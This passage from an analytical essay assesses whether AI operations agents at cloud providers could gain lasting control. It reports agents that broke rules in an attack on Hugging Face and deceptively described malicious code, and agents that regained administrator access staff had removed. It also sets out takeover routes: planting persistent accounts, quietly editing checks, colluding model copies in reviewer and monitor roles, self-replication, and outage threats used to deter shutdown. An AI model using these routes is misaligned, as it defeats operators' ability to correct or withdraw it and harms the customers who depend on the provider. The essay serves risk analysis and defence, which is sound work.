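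The agents shared a model, similar impossible tasks and a message board, so the attack does not show how much each factor contributed. Sol agents also took part, so using two models from the same developer did not prevent a joint failure.

The same average failure rate can pose different risks to a provider, depending on whether its agents' failures are correlated. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of acting seriously out of scope. If the agents fail independently, engineers will see about one case a day and can learn from it. If all the agents respond to the same rare trigger, there may be no cases for years and then 1,000 on one day. The average is the same, but in the second scenario the provider has a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of having no warning in its first year.

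For the same reason, the 700 attackers are detailed evidence of how two models behaved in one environment, not 700 independent pieces of evidence about AI agents. A thousand successful repairs by copies of one operations agent would likewise provide little evidence of how those copies would behave in a situation that none of them had encountered.

Agents can also make correlated errors with the agents that check them. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the Sol agent that reviewed the record did not clearly identify this as deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to recheck the case, it suggested that the first review might have overstated the concern. They found no specific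 evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately misled them. However, a shared tendency to accept other agents' explanations would weaken a review even if the agents had not agreed to deceive anyone.

### No known case in a provider's operations

No public case shows a production operations agent at Google, Amazon or Microsoft seeking control for itself. The clearest evidence of agents exceeding their limits comes from tests, training and experiments rather than production cases such as the Kiro incident.

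The absence of a known case is some evidence that such behaviour is rare or has not yet had serious effects. It would be stronger evidence if providers published what their agents attempt, including requests that automated checks refuse. Although OpenAI had access to its agents' records, it took until 20 July to connect them to an attack on another company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

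A provider could investigate an agent's motives by rerunning an incident in a copy of the environment and changing one condition at a time. If the agent stopped looking for credentials once it had a permitted way to finish the repair, that would suggest it had been over-zealous in pursuing the task. If it stopped when investigators removed a suspicious log entry, manipulation through that entry would be more likely. If it kept trying to gain access after the repair was complete, and did the same in unrelated tasks, that would be evidence of a persistent aim.

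## The argument from delegated operations to lasting control

No provider has reported an operations agent that sought control for itself, so the case for expecting one rests on argument. It has five premises:

1. Providers give AI agents write authority over their own control planes.
2. Speed, cost and the volume of changes lead providers to widen that authority and ask for fewer approvals.
3. A misaligned model could fill such a role without anyone recognising it.
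4. The model could turn its delegated authority into lasting control, which the legitimate operators could not withdraw in time to matter.
5. Lasting control of one provider would give power over others that firms and states could not undo in time.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If someone gave each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the conclusion would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Lowering only the fourth premise to 10% would reduce the conclusion's chance to about 2%.

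Most published threat models concern AI developers or critical infrastructure in general, not cloud operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, names three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has or can gain the access to do harm. The report includes cloud platforms among its examples of critical environments. The argument's first two premises concern the deployment environment, the third concerns the model's tendencies, and the last two depend largely on its capabilities.

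### Agents with write authority

Google's AI Operator changes production systems without approval during minor incidents, and Amazon's engineers have let Kiro change a live AWS service. But none of the three providers has described an agent with standing authority over the systems that place customers' machines or check permissions.

A critic can therefore accept the first premise and deny that it leads to lasting control. AI Operator chooses from a list of mitigations, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that no tool behind that list be able to take down production by itself, whoever calls it. The critic can agree that an agent can restart a program without agreeing that it can assign roles, and the fourth premise may need the authority to assign roles.

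One reply is that agents' authority can grow, and another is that agents also influence production through the code and configuration they write. Both are fair, but they make the argument depend on whether that authority does grow and on who checks the agents' work. The first premise is true of Google in a narrow sense. In the known case at Amazon, the agent used an engineer's permissions, and the public evidence about Microsoft is inconclusive.

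### Pressure to widen authority

Google's engineers argue that agents must make changes to production systems themselves to keep costs steady as development speeds up. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, explain why the pressure to delegate tends to increase. They describe companies delegating first the work, then its review, and finally the decisions. A process can run only as fast as its slowest stage, so each stage that people still handle becomes a more obvious bottleneck as the others speed up.

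Suppose an incident takes 60 minutes to resolve, including 10 spent waiting for an engineer's approval. Removing the approval saves a sixth of the time. If agents cut the other 50 minutes to 5, the approval takes up two thirds of the total, and removing it makes the response three times as fast.

AI developers have already delegated some of the oversight of AI agents to automated systems. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is about one in every one to two million of all records. People still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

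Developers may be a poor guide to cloud providers, however, because a failed experiment only wastes some computing time, while a failed region loses a provider customers. Providers also tighten their rules after failures, as AWS did when it required peer review after the Kiro outage. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) predict, without measuring it, that such care will erode because more capable agents bring larger gains from broader permissions. They add that an advanced system might widen its own access by exploiting a weakness or persuading people to grant more.

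The economic pressure is probably weakest for role assignments, where approval matters most, because they are rare and take little time to review. So the second premise is well supported for restarts and drains, but much less so for the permission systems an agent would need to reach.

### A misaligned model in the job

A provider would rely on tests to keep a misaligned model out of operations. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

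The main doubt concerns motive. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a scheming AI, which conceals its aims, with human insiders as described in British guidance. Under that guidance, malign behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. The AI safety case that the paper examines covers the first two but has little on motivation, without which the harmful course of events may never begin.

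Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found the experimental evidence thin and graded loss of control "weakly plausible". They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and had results that would carry over to real deployments. No study did well on the last criterion, and the two on autonomous replication had conflicting results.

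The grade describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is low. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack is much stronger evidence that agents will break rules outside a laboratory. It adds less evidence about their motives, because the agents seem to have mostly wanted to pass a test.

The third premise is only that a misaligned model could go unrecognised, which is hard to deny while the tests are this weak. But the weakness of the tests also makes the premise hard to disprove, because a well-behaved model and a misaligned one waiting for an opportunity would produce the same clean record. A provider therefore has reason to limit what any model can do, but not to conclude that its own model is probably misaligned.

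Stix and colleagues make a stronger claim. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if triggered by misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They consider it highly unlikely that society could remain in this state indefinitely without such a trigger, since nobody can guarantee that the chance is zero. But a chance above zero does not by itself make a trigger likely within a given period. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one trigger in 20 years is about 2%, and at 10% a year it is about 88%. They do not estimate which rate is closer to the truth.

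### Keeping authority after someone tries to withdraw it

Delegated authority becomes lasting control only if the model can keep that authority when the operators try to take it back, and if the control plane keeps accepting instructions that the model chooses while they try.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' most capable models and to private information about monitoring. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected that agents would be able to make such deployments substantially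 more robust in the following months.

These companies could leave the exercise without public notice at any point before they approved the release of private information, and they could redact what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The assessment may therefore slightly favor the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access that staff had removed, but OpenAI removed it again.

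According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider loss of control implausible, arguing that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems could not operate autonomously for long enough to cause loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that August, still called current capabilities insufficient, but it cited the earlier report for this, so it is not a separate finding.

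An operations agent would start with access that other systems would first have to acquire, so how much authority it has matters as much as the model's ability. The three cases below assume a capable, patient model with an aim of its own and differ in what the provider lets it do.

### An agent that can only drain and roll back

Suppose the model runs an agent that can only take clusters out of service and roll programs back to earlier versions. The agent's tools enforce limits on capacity and rate.

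An AI agent with operational access could drain healthy clusters or roll back a release that contained an urgent fix, and its copies could do the same to many services at once. Customers might have trouble using those services for hours.

However, the agent could not use any of this to keep its access. It can't create an account, edit its limits or choose who receives an alert. After engineers revoke its access, they still have to restore the clusters, but the agent has no further control. It might reintroduce an old security weakness through a rollback, but somebody with different access would have to exploit it.

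The model has a better chance through promotion. If it handles thousands of routine incidents well, the provider may give it broader authority, and it doesn't have to do anything suspicious in the meantime. But people make that decision, and they can refuse to let any agent assign roles, however good its record. As long as they refuse and the tools work as intended, the fourth premise is false for this agent.

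### An agent that can change roles or the checks

In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Suppose the operations agent has this kind of access, or can edit the rules that an automated check applies to it.

The agent can now give other accounts authority that remains after its own is revoked. Suppose it has given 20 accounts the power to authorize others by the time engineers notice, and the engineers have a 95% chance of finding each account, independently of the rest. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Any account they miss could authorize new ones, and the engineers would have to start searching again.

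Engineers could remove illegitimate accounts without finding each one. They could cancel every role granted since a certain date, or restore the permissions system from a copy they trust. Either would also remove legitimate accounts. Staff would lose access, automation would stop, and some services would probably fail until people had rebuilt the missing permissions.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the difference between regaining control at extreme cost and being unable to regain it. Which of these applies here depends on whether the engineers keep some authority that the agent cannot change. If the agent can rewrite every administrator's permissions, or the software that restores the trusted copy, nobody inside the system can overrule it.

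The agent would have to reach that point unnoticed. Granting roles leaves records, and engineers can set an alert for every new grant. Changing a check might attract less attention, because a small edit can look like maintenance and have no effect for weeks. Detection could realistically take weeks, as it did when thieves used Microsoft's signing key to read mail.

The fourth premise could be true of this agent, but only if a provider gave the agent authority over its most sensitive systems and left no person or system with authority over the agent. No provider has said it has done either.

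### One model family in every job

Suppose no single agent has much authority. One repairs services, another reviews code, and a third reads the logs and tells engineers what the other two have been doing. All three use versions of the same model.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns about a similar arrangement inside AI companies, where no single checkpoint captures the combined risk of a system that can call other AI systems, modify the code they depend on and start training runs that affect future systems. Google separates its coding and reviewing agents, but is also adopting a protocol that lets specialised agents work together towards larger goals.

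Using the same model for the reviewer and the monitor can make the two checks little better than one. If each independently misses 10% of harmful changes, 1% get past both. If the monitor instead misses 80% of the changes that the reviewer missed, because both accept the same explanations, 8% get past both.

A shared blind spot would let mistakes through, but nobody would gain control unless the copies pushed towards the same outcome. They might do so without communicating if training had given them the same aim and each could recognise a change that served it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence for correlated failures in deployed systems as limited. In the Hugging Face attack a few months later, copies did act together, but they were communicating.

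One engineer who read the original logs could expose the whole scheme. But engineers who see only the third agent's summaries might never have a reason to open the logs, and Anthropic's figures show how small a share people may read. A provider could reduce this risk by using a monitor from another developer, or by planting harmful changes and counting how many the agents report.

This is the most credible route to lasting control, because the agents could do more together than a list of each one's permissions would show. Even so, they would need a change that widened their authority and that no fixed check or person stopped.

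Providers also replace their models, and an aim that one version has is lost unless the next version has it too. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which agents that help to train and test their successors pass on their misalignment. An agent that only repairs cloud services has no part in that work. Google comes closer to the necessary conditions because it both trains models and uses them in operations, and it fine-tunes some on its own tools and common failures. But there is no public evidence that its operations agents could influence training in this way.

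### Sudden seizure and gradual dependence

In a sudden seizure of control, a model would use its authority to shut the operators out within hours or days. Stix and colleagues discuss a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow but possible. Stix and colleagues call this "bounded" loss of control and reserve "strict" for permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios they plotted were bounded.

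People can gradually become dependent on agents without the agents seizing control. They keep the formal right to intervene but lose the skill, staff or tools to use it. Suppose a provider's agents take 3,000 actions a day, each of which would take a person 20 minutes. Doing that work by hand would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If the provider had cut its on-call staff to 40, they could still press an emergency stop, but they couldn't run the service for long afterwards.

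Trust can have the same effect as staff cuts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to generate about 250 ways in which control of an AI system might fail, then condensed them into about 30. In one of these, the system performs well, so people become overconfident and stop checking its outputs. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened.

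The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as passive loss of control, which it discusses separately from systems that actively undermine oversight. The report says it is highly speculative that weaker skills could impair human oversight in critical sectors. Uuk and colleagues excluded passive loss of control from their review, so their cautious grade does not apply to it.

A provider would become as dependent on well-behaved agents as on misaligned ones, because either would leave it with too few people who could run operations without them. The operators could then no longer withdraw the agents' authority in time, even though the agents would not necessarily be steering the company. A misaligned model would benefit from waiting, because fewer people would be able to resist a later seizure of control.

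Gradual dependence is currently the more likely of the two. Google's engineers have already written that preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive, and dependence can develop without a model that has hidden aims. Dependence also develops slowly enough for a provider to notice and rehire, if it measures how long its staff could run operations without AI agents.

### Sabotage and command

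A model with write authority could damage a provider far more easily than it could run one, since a single faulty record was enough to cause Google's June 2025 outage. If each improper instruction had a 99% chance of going unnoticed, a model that issued 300 of them would have about a 5% chance of avoiding notice every time (0.99³⁰⁰).

This is a good reason for providers to worry about sabotage first, but what a misaligned model would try to do depends on its aim. Crashing the provider would stop any model that runs on the provider's servers, which would defeat most aims that take time. A model could also use sabotage to help it take or keep control, for example by threatening an outage to discourage engineers from shutting it down. But the operators would learn from the threat that the model was misaligned, and it could no longer pass as a routine repair agent.

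### Human insiders

Cloud providers already give engineers dangerous powers and have survived doing so. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny the city control over parts of it. He gave up the passwords only after police jailed him in 2008.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, use his case and several espionage cases to argue that AI models in sensitive government work can pose an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of people. Most insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that misbehaviour in a controlled test does not mean a model will behave that way in deployment.

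Organisations defend against human insiders by dividing power among them, and this may work less well against AI agents, so "indistinguishable" goes too far. Suppose a harmful change needs three people, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to take part. The chance that all three are willing is one in a billion. If copies of one model do all three jobs, it could be as high as one in 1,000. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that agents have the broad access of insiders but could act at the scale of outsiders, and so might overwhelm security methods that depend on human labour.

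In other ways a model is easier to deal with than a person. Its operators can keep a record of everything it read and wrote, and rerun it in a copy of the situation. They can also withdraw all its copies at once, and as long as they can do that, they don't need to be able to jail it.

An agent may also replace human access, and one that let a provider remove a thousand people's permissions could lower the overall risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests a standard that could apply here, which is that a developer should argue that using a model internally carries no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools, but need not show that it carries no risk. A provider could compare an agent with the engineers whose access it replaces. An agent that can only drain and roll back would probably be less risky than those engineers,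 while a single model doing three jobs that used to check one another would be riskier.

### Power over a provider's customers

So much computing depends on three companies that lasting control of one would affect many organizations outside it. Whoever had that control could withhold service from a hospital, a bank or an AI developer, although technical barriers would make it harder to read these customers' data.

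People would still control the buildings, the power supply and the cables. A government could order networks to stop carrying the provider's traffic, or send police into a data centre to shut down the servers, which would also stop any model running on them. A model is therefore very unlikely to keep control of a provider permanently unless it has copies elsewhere or people who act for it.

A model working inside a cloud provider faces weaker obstacles to copying itself than other models do. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. An agent whose job includes starting machines might not face those checks. The report also notes that a system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to replicate that a customer service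 chatbot lacks.

The fifth premise also depends on what counts as undoing the control in time. A customer with 10 petabytes of data and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would need about 93 days to copy it to another provider. A customer that kept a second copy elsewhere could move much faster, if the other provider had enough capacity. Many customers would have no such copy, and a shutdown would leave them without service until it ended.

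Officials would have to choose that disruption, which would be harder if the model were causing no obvious problems. Few ministers would order a shutdown over a suspicious log entry while hospital systems were still working. Firms and states could probably regain control eventually. The fifth premise is plausible if it means that this might take weeks and cause great harm, but not that it would be impossible.

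### The shorter route through an AI developer

A misaligned model might have better opportunities inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that developers would deploy the most advanced systems internally first. Pistillo and colleagues report in their paper on handoff that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February.

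Agents at AI developers can already be close to the training, testing and monitoring of future models, whereas an operations agent at a cloud provider would first have to move from repairing services to changing permissions. Delegation has also gone further at the developers, and outsiders know more about it. METR's assessment covered four developers, including Google, but did not cover Amazon or Microsoft as cloud providers.

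A model that controlled an AI developer's infrastructure could influence its successors but could not switch off a hospital's servers. Control of a hyperscaler's infrastructure would give the model power over customers, including AI developers that rent the company's computers. Google is both an AI developer and a hyperscaler, so a model there could gain both kinds of power.

The objection makes a strong case that trouble would start at a developer, since a model seeking more influence would probably find it sooner there, but the hyperscalers would still be at risk. Agents that interfered with training at a developer could pass an aim to a model that a cloud provider later used for operations. The provider's engineers might be unable to detect that aim, but they would still decide which roles the model received.
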